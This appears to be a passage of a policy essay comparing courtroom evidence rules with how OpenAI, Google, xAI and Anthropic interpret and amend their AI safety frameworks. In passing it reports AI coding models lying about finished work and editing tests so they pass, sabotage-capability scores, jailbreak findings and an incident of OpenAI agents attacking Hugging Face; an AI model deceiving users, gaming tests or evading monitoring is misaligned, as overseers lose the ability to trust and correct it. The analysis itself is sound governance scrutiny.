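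In 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology looked more closely at several forensic methods. It considered fingerprint comparison valid but much more error-prone than juries were likely to assume, with a false-match rate that could be as high as 1 in 306 in one study and 1 in 18 in another. It found only one suitably designed study of whether examiners can match bullets to a gun, which was not enough to show that the method is valid. Bite-mark examiners could not even agree consistently on whether an injury was a human bite. The Department of Justice declined to adopt the council's recommendations on admissibility. Courts mostly continued to accept such evidence, although some limited how certain an expert could claim to be.

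One federal judge's change of mind illustrates how hard it was to exclude a familiar method. In January 2002 Louis Pollak ruled in *United States v. Llera Plaza* that fingerprint examiners could not tell a jury that two prints matched, because nobody had adequately tested their ability to do so. The government asked him to reconsider, and in March he admitted the testimony, even though he still did not think scientists had tested the method properly. The examiners' professional standards reassured him, and he knew of no errors by certified FBI examiners.

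Michael Risinger's *Navigating Expert Reliability* (2000) examined how judges applied *Daubert* to different parties. Companies facing civil lawsuits usually succeeded when they challenged the reliability of plaintiffs' experts. Criminal defendants almost always failed when they challenged the prosecution's experts, while prosecutors usually succeeded in excluding defence experts.

Even if the plaintiffs' experts were worse, that is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the two scientific councils later found serious weaknesses in the methods prosecutors relied on. Money probably matters too, since a drug company can pay scientists to find fault with an opposing expert and most criminal defendants can't. Judges may also be more reluctant to weaken a murder prosecution than a claim for damages. Risinger relied on published opinions, which leave out many routine decisions.

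Some judges also treated weaknesses in expert testimony as reasons to give it less weight, not to exclude it. They held that a jury should decide whether an expert had enough data or had applied a method properly. A 2000 amendment to Rule 702 had made these questions conditions of admissibility, so jurors were hearing evidence that judges should have screened first. An amendment of December 2023 states explicitly that the party offering an expert must show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets each condition. The committee behind it wrote that it was correcting courts that had misapplied the existing rule. It also warned forensic experts against claiming complete certainty when their method is subjective.

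### Who objects, who decides and who loses

Both rules worked best when someone had the motive and the means to object. A defendant facing prison has a strong motive to challenge an illegal search, and so does a company that could lose a large claim because of the plaintiff's expert. A poor defendant has the same motive to challenge a bullet comparison but may have no expert to explain what is wrong with it.

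The judge's independence from the body that gathered the evidence also mattered. Washington's prosecutors dropped weak cases before trial because they expected a judge to suppress the evidence. But formal independence was not enough when judges shared the aims of the police or did not want to call them liars.

Finally, excluding evidence changed police behavior only when officers stood to lose something they valued. Chicago's police kept raiding gambling dens illegally because they lost little when the cases collapsed. Narcotics officers lost convictions they wanted, and some responded by searching legally and others by lying. The threat of loss therefore improved practice only where officers could not easily lie about a search.

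An AI company's internal release review usually lacks the first two conditions, because no participant has a stake in excluding evidence as a defendant does, and the executives who decide also run the company that produced the evidence.

A release gate can meet the third condition, the threat of a loss. But the executives who would bear that loss also decide whether the results count, whereas in court a judge decides whether to suppress evidence the police collected.

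## Late evidence and narrow readings of the rules

AI companies rarely admit to breaking their own safety rules. When critics accuse them, the companies usually reply that the rule does not cover the model in question, or that they complied in a way the public cannot see. Most of the disputes of 2025 and 2026 were therefore about the meaning of a few terms, such as "release", "frontier model" and "material increase".

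Many of the accusations came from the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that records how AI companies change or violate their safety policies. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* presents the group's findings on OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. The group wants stricter rules, so it has a reason to read the existing ones strictly, while the companies have the opposite incentive.

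### Safety reports published after the release

Between February and July 2025, three leading developers released four AI products without a safety report. They published reports for three of the products weeks later.

| Product | First available | Safety report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February | 23 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April | 22 days |
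| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No system card | – |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August | 42 days |

At the White House in July 2023, OpenAI and Google promised to publish reports on all major public releases of models more powerful than the best existing ones. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) lists what Google agreed to include, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, the model's limitations and the results of adversarial testing. All three companies also promised transparency about their risk assessments in Seoul in 2024. None of these promises came with a deadline, so a company could publish its report weeks after releasing a model without clearly breaking its word.

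OpenAI first offered Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports, to subscribers who paid $200 a month. It published the system card more than three weeks later, on the day it extended the product to cheaper plans, and wrote that it had tested the agent before the first launch. The card was late if "release" means the day the first customers get access, but on time if it means the day most customers do.

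Google made a similar argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anyone could use the model for free from 25 March, and Google advertised that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". On 3 April the head of product for Gemini told a reporter that there was no model card because the company considered the release "experimental". The campaign group PauseAI records the exchange in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. Google published the card on 16 April, together with a "preview" version that PauseAI describes as essentially the same model.

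The "experimental" label would better justify the delayed report if Google had given the model only to a few testers. A member of the public who wanted to cause harm could do as much with the experimental version as with the preview. Google's reading also lets a company postpone its report for as long as it keeps the label.

When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, a spokesperson explained that it was "not a frontier model". This was a reasonable description, because OpenAI already had reasoning models that were more capable overall. In May the company opened a web page with safety test scores for its models, including GPT-4.1. But OpenAI itself decided which models counted as frontier models. The second version of its Preparedness Framework, dated the day after GPT-4.1's release, applies to "every frontier model" that OpenAI plans to deploy externally. It gives o1 and o3 as examples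 but doesn't define the term. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides.

xAI gave no explanation at all when it released Grok 4. According to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, the company did not answer questions about whether a system card existed or would appear. Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety who advises xAI, denied that it had done no safety testing. He wrote that the company had run "dangerous capability evals", but he gave no results. The model card that xAI eventually published is dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch.

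### Tests that outsiders cannot see

Google also told reporters that it had tested its model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Unpublished tests can meet the first of the Seoul commitments, which requires companies to assess a model's risks before they deploy it, but not a duty to publish. Critics had accused Google and xAI mainly of failing to publish.

PauseAI accuses Google of violating only the "spirit" of the commitment to assess risks. But it says Google explicitly violated another commitment, which requires companies to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments take part in the assessment. Google could have met this requirement by stating that no government had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. It did not answer direct questions about the British and American government institutes, although it had given the British institute earlier Gemini models to test. The first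 model card did not mention external testing. A revised card of 28 April mentioned "third party external testers" without naming them, and according to PauseAI, none of Google's reports up to June revealed whether governments were involved.

The Seoul commitments let a company withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or expose commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. This exception could justify leaving out the details of a biology test, but it is harder to see how it could cover the name of a government institute. Under the commitments, companies should still share with their home governments the details they can't make public.

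If a company does not publish its test results, outsiders cannot tell whether a model passed, failed or was not properly tested. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wondered which tests xAI had run on Grok 4, whether it had run them well, and whether the results called for more safeguards. Marks works for a competitor, but users were already finding problems that xAI had not documented. When asked for its opinion on a political subject, Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's views first. xAI acknowledged this and changed the model's instructions. A system card might not have mentioned the behaviour, but without one outsiders could not find out whether xAI had known about it.

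Outsiders can only check results they have seen, so a late report also delays verification. If a rule excluded unverified evidence, Google and xAI could not have used their unpublished tests to justify releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 4, however good the tests were.

### Gemini 3 Deep Think and the meaning of a new model

A company can also publish a safety report on time and then apply it to a more capable system. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult problems. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, Zvi complains that Google released it without any discussion of safety.

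Google's Frontier Safety Framework commits the company to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", according to Gallagher. The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published any new evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro model, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had run additional safety evaluations, which confirmed the model was safe to launch.

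A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher takes this as a sign that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If so, the public had access to an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google referred to tests of the previous one. The timing suggests this but doesn't prove it, because a developer can raise a model's scores by letting it spend more computation on each problem, without changing the model itself.

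Google's first reply would be weak even if it was accurate, because the clause depends on capabilities and performance, not on whether the underlying model is new. A rise from 31.1% to 84.6% is a material increase on almost any reading. The clause as Gallagher quotes it also covers performance in general, though Google might object that solving abstract puzzles has little to do with building weapons or attacking computers.

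The second reply is better, because Google would have met a duty to evaluate if it had tested the updated system. But the spokesperson's answers did not show which dangers the additional tests covered or what their results were. The public had to take Google's word that the old evidence was still good enough, and then that the new evidence was good too.

OpenAI's framework covers this situation in more detail, including updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability" and changes to a product that make its existing safety reports "no longer reasonably applicable". Under this wording, OpenAI could not defend a release just by saying that the underlying model was old. It could still decide that an increase in capability was expected or not significant.

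### xAI's limit on lying

A number leaves less room for interpretation than a phrase like "material increase". xAI published the full version of its framework in August 2025, six months after its own deadline. The company had dropped the capability thresholds in its draft, but the new version contained a numerical limit on dishonesty. According to Gallagher, xAI may not deploy a model that lies more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. Researchers ask the model neutrally what it believes, then pressure it to claim something else and count how often it contradicts that belief.

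One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. The company argued that the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. This has some logic, since programmers are less likely than other users to ask for the kind of statement that MASK tests. But if xAI thought coding models should be exempt, it could have said so in the framework the week before.

Gallagher objects that the risk of losing control is greater with models that carry out tasks on their own, as coding models do. Dishonesty can also cause practical problems in programming, because the user relies on the model to report what it has done. Zvi quotes a programmer who found that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, like other models, would "lie about finishing work" and change tests to make them pass, so he had to build his own system to check its output.

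The Midas Project counts this as a case of a company ignoring its own rules. It is closer to a narrow reading, because xAI published the score and gave a reason why the limit did not apply, but the result was the same as if there had been no limit.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which came in just under the limit at 49%. Gallagher calls this its "honesty rate", but the model would only be below the limit if 49% is the rate at which it lied. A margin of one percentage point is too small to mean much. On a test with 1,000 questions, a model whose true rate was 51% would score 49% or lower about one time in ten, by chance alone. A developer that tested several versions could easily find one that passed.

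The score could also mean that the rule worked. If xAI's engineers had a model slightly over the limit and trained it until it was under, the rule changed what the company released. Many scores just below 50% and none just above would be good evidence of this, though they wouldn't show whether the models had become more honest in general or only on MASK. A single score could be luck. A company could also follow the rule and still release a model that lied in almost half of the test cases.

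### GPT-5.3-Codex and safeguards against misalignment

The dispute over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex attracted the most attention because the company's promises had become enforceable under California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) a month earlier. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the model, released on 5 February 2026, as the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. A model reaches the High level if it removes obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets.

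OpenAI did not have definitive evidence that the model could do this. It used three tests, which covered finding software flaws, carrying out complete attacks on a simulated network, and consistency. The new model scored 90% on consistency, while the previous coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had scored 87%, which was not enough to pass. Because the new model was the first to pass the warning scores on all three tests, OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution.

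The Preparedness Framework then requires safeguards against misuse by customers and, "for large-scale internal deployment", against misalignment. The misalignment safeguards are meant to protect OpenAI from its own model, for example if the model tried to get around the company's monitoring. The system card lists several safeguards against misuse. For internal use, OpenAI wrote that it had been monitoring its models for five months, but only after the fact. This monitoring could not prevent harm well enough for a Safeguards Report, the document in which the company explains why its protections are sufficient.

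In a note in the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It had meant to require the safeguards only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, so it did not consider the safeguards required. The Midas Project accused the company of violating its framework and therefore the law.

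The disputed clause is in a table with columns for the capability threshold, the risk, and the safeguards. The phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appears in the risk column, where OpenAI describes how a model could bypass its technical controls. The other two columns do not mention autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Zvi agreed, as did Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI.

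OpenAI's reading has more support than these critics allow. The phrase was in the text from the beginning, and it describes the danger that the safeguards address. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI lists a misalignment report as a "potential response" if a model with High capabilities also has long-range autonomy. This entry would be redundant for cybersecurity, though not for biology, if every model with High cyber capability needed the safeguards anyway. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary written long before the dispute, also found the text confusing. It said that High cyber capability "probably" triggered the safeguards, but that autonomy might be the crucial condition.

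Another part of the framework supports the critics' reading. It lists claims that a Safeguards Report can use to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm, and one of them is "Lack of Autonomous Capability". This suggests that a model's limited autonomy is an argument to make in the report, not a reason to skip it. If OpenAI had made that argument in a report, its Safety Advisory Group would have had to assess whether the evidence was sufficient. On balance the critics' reading fits the text better, but the clause is badly drafted.

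Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, the company still had to establish that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It acknowledged that it had no robust tests for this and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which measures how well a model completes tasks on a computer's command line. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson said that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in these tests and that internal experts had confirmed this. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The new model scored 77.3% on TerminalBench 2.0, up from 64%.

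Evidence from outside testers was mixed. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that GPT-5.3-Codex continued to make progress and produce new results on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. This is relevant to autonomy, but OpenAI's definition requires a model to carry out a whole operation without direction, including deceiving people if necessary. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that the model rarely deceived anyone covertly. But it was more capable of sabotage than GPT-5.2, with an average test score of 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75.

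OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule this out, but as lacking autonomy because it had no evidence of autonomy. Zvi argues that the company should have applied the same standard to both and put the safeguards in place until it had a proper test. The spokesperson's case relied entirely on OpenAI's own tests and experts, so a rule against unverified evidence would have excluded it. With that rule and the burden of proof on the company, even OpenAI's narrow reading would have required the safeguards.

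OpenAI also had to interpret the rule on misuse, which allowed it to release the model only if it had "sufficiently minimized" the risk. Its testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get a model to answer many different forbidden requests. They found six that worked completely and 14 that worked partly. The British government's AI Security Institute took about ten hours to develop one that succeeded on 77.8% of a set of forbidden cyber requests when testers could retry up to 200 times. OpenAI decided that the jailbreaks its own testers found did not have to delay the launch. It reasoned that jailbreaks were hard to find, that it would still monitor anyone who used one, and that it could fix them quickly.

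Excluding unverified evidence would have made little difference to this decision. The British institute's result came from outside the company and was unfavourable, but OpenAI released the model anyway, because "sufficiently" was for the company to judge.

OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident" of its compliance with SB 53. The California Attorney General's office, which enforces the law, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, experts again questioned whether the company had properly implemented the safeguards for internal use, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026). The attack showed that the danger the clause addresses was real, but it does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy five months earlier.

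### Missing risk tiers for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which it designated as the document that California's law requires. The framework covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For each except manipulation, it describes three tiers of rising capability. The Midas Project soon accused OpenAI of not using the tiers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the company assigned no tiers in its system cards for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

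Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that the law lets companies choose their own rules and then requires them to follow those rules. OpenAI replied that it was confident in its compliance and that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. OpenAI did assess the models under the framework in the system cards, and it designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity.

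OpenAI promised less in the new framework than the accusation implies. The company estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and publishes details of its assessments "in system cards or in other reporting" when a model launches. It does not promise to publish a tier for every model. The tiers also do not require fixed safeguards, because OpenAI adapts its protections to each model "as appropriate". Publishing a tier would therefore not have obliged the company to change the release.

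For cyberattacks, the missing tiers make little difference. The framework describes the third tier in almost the same words that the Preparedness Framework uses for the Critical threshold, so anyone who compares the documents can work out where Astra belongs. For manipulation, OpenAI wrote that it was still developing an approach and preferred monitoring after release to testing beforehand.

The accusation is strongest on loss of control. OpenAI wrote in the framework that it currently estimates the probability and severity of this risk. If it did so for Astra, it should have published some details at launch. The Preparedness Framework is not an adequate substitute, because it has no category for loss of control as a whole, though its AI self-improvement category covers part of the subject. Autonomy and undermining safeguards are among its research categories, for which OpenAI promises to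 share findings only "where feasible".

A published assessment would have helped outsiders after the events of July. A model belongs in the second tier for loss of control if it performs complex, sustained tasks about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection in various tests. OpenAI calls most of these tiers "exploratory", which is a fair reason to be cautious about assigning one, but the company could have explained that uncertainty in the system card.

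### Who decides what the rule means

In all these disputes, the company that wanted to release the model decided what its own rule meant. Google decided what "experimental" meant, xAI decided that a coding model was exempt, and OpenAI decided which models were at the frontier and which lacked autonomy. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such disagreements before a model goes on sale. Critics can only publish their own reading afterwards.

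The companies do not always choose the lenient interpretation. OpenAI could have argued that three points on a consistency test did not make GPT-5.3-Codex a High cyber risk, and so avoided both the extra safeguards and the accusation. Zvi, who believes that OpenAI violated its framework, also worries that if regulators punish the company, they will partly be punishing it for making good commitments and admitting that it did not meet them. A company with a vaguer framework and a less candid system card would have been less open to criticism.

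Someone has to interpret the rules, and the developers know their models best. They wrote the rules before the models existed, so some clauses were bound to fit badly. But courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, because that party could have made it clearer. Applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, this principle would have required the safeguards.

Companies can reduce the problem by giving another body the power to approve releases, but they can also bypass that body. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review the release of OpenAI's most powerful models. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, alleged that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the tests had involved GPT-4, but later confirmed that they had. If Microsoft did not have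 the board's approval, the tests broke the rule under any reading of it.

The Midas Project argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. Outsiders could then have objected while the company could still add the safeguards. Instead, OpenAI announced its interpretation in the system card on launch day.

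## Changing the rule before it applies

A company that reads its own rule narrowly risks an argument about what the rule means. If it changes the rule before it applies to a model, critics have no breach to point to. Only someone who compares the old versions will notice that the model would have failed an earlier version.

A company can weaken a rule in three ways by amending it. It can lower a requirement, for example by shortening the list of attackers its security must withstand. It can redefine a threshold so that a more capable model still falls below it. Or it can move a commitment into a non-binding document, such as a list of goals. Anthropic has done all three with its Responsible Scaling Policy. It also publishes the old versions and a list of changes, so outsiders can trace how the policy has changed.

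### From the first version to Claude Opus 4

The first version, from September 2023, introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic modelled loosely on the American government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Each higher level required stricter safeguards. Anthropic defined the levels up to ASL-3 and promised to define ASL-4 by the time it had a model at ASL-3. The promise was meant to stop the company from building a model and then choosing a standard to suit it. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called its commitment to pause when safety procedures fell behind "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

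After a year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported four shortfalls, all of which it considered to pose minimal risk. In one case, it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Version 2.0 of the policy, from October 2024, extended the interval to six months because Anthropic had found that the shorter one forced its teams to test often instead of thoroughly. In another case, the tests in one field had not been designed to establish the safety margin the policy required, and the new version dropped the fixed margin.

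The same version redefined a threshold. Under the original policy, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help automatically required stronger safeguards. From October 2024, this ability led only to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards, because Anthropic no longer thought that the level first chosen justified ASL-3. But Anthropic also added a threshold for automated AI research, which the first version lacked, so not all the amendments loosened the policy.

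In version 2.1, of March 2025, Anthropic dropped the promise to define the next level in advance. It explained that dangerous capabilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It described some capabilities that would require more than ASL-3, such as substantial help for the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state, but no longer promised to have the tests for them ready. Anthropic disclosed in the policy's changelog that it had dropped the promise, but the summary on its web page mentions only what replaced it.

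On 14 May 2025 Anthropic lowered its ASL-3 security standard by reducing the range of attackers it had to stop. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, which its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes as the company's first model deployed under that standard.

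Anthropic argued that the change made little difference to the danger. Its main concern about weapons was that many people might use a model without safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft by one of the few employees able to steal the model. This argument is reasonable, but it would have been equally reasonable in January, and the company made the change when it was about to need it.

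A later account by Holden Karnofsky makes the timing look worse. Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on this one. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he writes that people disagreed about what the ASL-3 standard required, and that some thought it covered technical employees with authorised access to the model weights. He considers covering them unrealistic in the time Anthropic had, but thinks the company probably met the lower standard. The amendment therefore removed a reading of the rule that, by his account, Anthropic probably had not met.

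### Version 3.0 and the pledge to pause

In version 2.2, Anthropic still described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, ended that commitment. Anthropic moved the safeguards it thought more dangerous models would need into recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It put its own plans into a Frontier Safety Roadmap of "public goals", which it explicitly distinguished from hard commitments.

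Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on competitors. One applies when Anthropic is clearly in the lead. Another applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a similarly capable model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic would then hold back its own models until it matched those competitors.

Four more versions followed in less than five months, and some of the changes made the policy stricter. In April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July the company promised to disclose every redaction in its public risk reports, but it also reduced the number of employees who must receive the full text.

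In May 2026 Anthropic redefined its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. The February version covered models that could "significantly help" attackers, such as a moderately resourced team backed by experts. The May version covers only models that can replace scarce specialists, of whom Anthropic suggests there may be hundreds in the world. A model that made an expert team much faster without replacing its experts could therefore cross the old threshold but not the new one. But the old version required damage far beyond that of COVID-19, and the new version requires only comparable damage. Anthropic's published reason for the change was a single clause about better tracking the threat. Its next major public release, Fable 5, came in June.

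The threshold for automated research changed too. In February it was a model that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. By July it was either the ability to replace all of Anthropic's research staff or a dramatic acceleration in progress. Dramatic acceleration meant progress twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and also twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate it had seen without such help. Anthropic added that constant or slowing progress would not count as acceleration, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. So if progress from other sources halved and AI made up the difference, the July threshold would not be met unless the models could replace the whole research staff.

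This looks like a change that would let Anthropic avoid declaring the threshold met, but in November Anthropic declared it met anyway.

### Karnofsky's and Kaplan's defence

Karnofsky had pushed for version 3.0 since February 2025. He argues that the old policy distorted the company's judgement of its own models. If Anthropic had declared that a model reached the next threshold for weapons or automated research, the policy would have required it to slow down or stop unilaterally. People generally understood the safeguards for those levels to include protection against state-backed hackers. The company's leaders thought models might well reach the thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing, perhaps for years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities".

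Karnofsky doesn't believe that this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. His admission that the pressure existed is still valuable evidence because he is an insider, although it also supports the change he wanted.

Karnofsky also thinks that pausing alone would have achieved little, because a company can lose confidence that its model is safe long before it can convince anyone else that the model is dangerous. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after work that included a well-resourced randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. In Karnofsky's view, a company that paused in that situation would seem alarmist, and some of its rivals would welcome the opportunity. According to Gallagher, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, similarly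 told *Time* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

Karnofsky also has reasons besides competition for wanting to be able to correct rules. In 2023 nobody knew which safeguards would be practical three years later, and a rigid promise can commit staff to the wrong work. He worries that the emphasis on protecting model weights led Anthropic to neglect more routine security. People who find a rule unreasonable may also follow its wording and ignore its purpose.

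Karnofsky does credit the old policy with one success. Making Anthropic's models resistant to jailbreaks for biological and chemical weapons required many departments to cooperate, and he believes the company would not have managed it without something like the policy. If he is right, this rule was binding, and he thinks it worked because the goal was difficult but achievable. A critic in the comments on his post doubted that the achievement was worth much, estimating that about ten hours of effort could still jailbreak basically any model, but admitted to only about five hours of thinking about the subject.

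### The critics' answers

The same critic wrote that Anthropic employees had compared the policy on more than a dozen occasions to Odysseus having himself tied to the mast before he heard the Sirens. The critic argued that a company that can change a commitment whenever it likes has not committed itself to anything. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression that the policy was binding, but says it always allowed revisions and included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. After a year of work on version 3.0, he also rejects the idea that the company can revise the policy at any time.

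Another commenter had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the promise to pause. The commenter wrote that people had chosen careers because of that promise. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected fundamental changes to such a new kind of policy, and that he had seen few specific examples of people who had relied on the old policy. A third commenter thought Karnofsky's financial interest in Anthropic deserved more attention.

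A weakness in the defence is that Anthropic could have relieved the pressure on its judgement in another way. Staff had a reason to conclude that dangerous capabilities were absent because the company both judged the evidence and faced the consequence of an unwelcome answer. Anthropic removed that consequence, when it could have kept it and let outsiders judge the evidence.

Karnofsky explains why such outsiders would have been hard to find. Anthropic's employees have social ties to many people in AI safety and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review its work. An unreasonable reviewer could also do a lot of damage, because the company could not easily respond in public without revealing confidential information. These are good reasons to introduce outside review carefully. Outside review would also not have made the safeguards any easier to build. But neither problem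 prevented Anthropic from keeping the pledge until it found suitable reviewers.

The declaration of November 2026 supports both sides. Karnofsky had predicted that being honest about risks would be easier once the consequences were less drastic, and less than nine months later Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research. Critics can reply that Anthropic abandoned the pledge to pause just before it would have mattered. The old and new thresholds differ, though, so the November findings might not have triggered the old pledge.

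Gallagher accepts much of Karnofsky's description, but she sees it as a reason to impose the requirements on every developer. She thinks they failed because they applied to Anthropic alone. She notes that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies "once they become inconvenient".

### A separate framework for California

Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 but did not use its Responsible Scaling Policy as the framework the law requires. Just before the law took effect in January 2026, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and kept its detailed commitments in the voluntary policy. Gallagher describes the new framework as significantly thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them.

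Anthropic says it keeps the documents separate so that the policy can focus on its most important measures against catastrophic risk. SB 53 also defines some terms differently. For example, it sets specific thresholds for "catastrophic risk", while Anthropic uses the term in its plain meaning. These reasons explain why the company might want two documents, but not why the legally binding one should promise less.

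When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, about eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, it only had to change its voluntary policy. It could also have dropped the pledge from a legal framework, because the law lets developers amend their frameworks if they publish the changes and a justification. But breaking the pledge before amending the framework would have been illegal, whereas a company is free to break a voluntary commitment without amending it first.

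### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their pledges to pause, and called such changes "moving the goalposts", according to Axios. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities without comparable protection.

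OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Both companies' rules take competitors into account, but OpenAI's clause is stricter on paper when the facts are unclear. OpenAI's own requirements stay in force if it cannot find out how well a rival protects its model. Anthropic's promise to delay does not apply if Anthropic cannot find this out, and it expects that it will often lack the necessary information.

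OpenAI's rule is less strict once a careless rival has released a dangerous system. If the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could weaken its own considerably and still be more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk may not prevent this either, since a second dangerous system adds less risk when one is already available. OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions are met.

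The public announcement is the clause's main advantage over an ordinary amendment. METR had similarly suggested in 2023 that a developer that carried on because of its rivals would tell its employees, board and the authorities that it was using the exception and that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic needed such an exception. He decided against it because he expected that nobody would be alarmed, and that other developers would learn they could scrap commitments as soon as those commitments became inconvenient. Even so, the public would have learned from an exception which model didn't meet the standard, and when.

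### Telling correction from evasion

Four facts about an amendment can help show whether it corrects or evades a rule: when it was made relative to the model it affects, who approved it, whether the company published its reasons, and whether the old rule still applied to models already in testing. Anthropic's amendments are a good test of these criteria.

| Amendment | Timing | Published reason |
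|---|---|---|
| October 2024: six months between rounds of tests instead of three | After Anthropic had missed a deadline by three days | Shorter intervals led to less thorough tests |
| March 2025: no promise to define the next level in advance | 52 days before Claude Opus 4 | Capabilities do not fit into discrete levels |
| May 2025: no protection required against sophisticated insiders | 8 days before Claude Opus 4 | Few employees could steal the model |
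| February 2026: no general pledge to pause | Less than nine months before Anthropic declared its research threshold met | A pause by one company could make the world less safe |
| May 2026: new threshold for novel weapons | Weeks before Fable 5 | The new wording fits the threat better |
| July 2026: new threshold for automated research | Four months before Anthropic declared it met | Constant progress would not show that AI development was accelerating |

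The May 2025 change is the most suspicious because of its timing. Testing a new flagship model takes longer than the eight days between that change and the release of Claude Opus 4, so the model must have been in testing when Anthropic lowered the standard. xAI dropped the thresholds in its draft framework after Grok 4 had already exceeded them, which would look even worse, but the draft was never in force.

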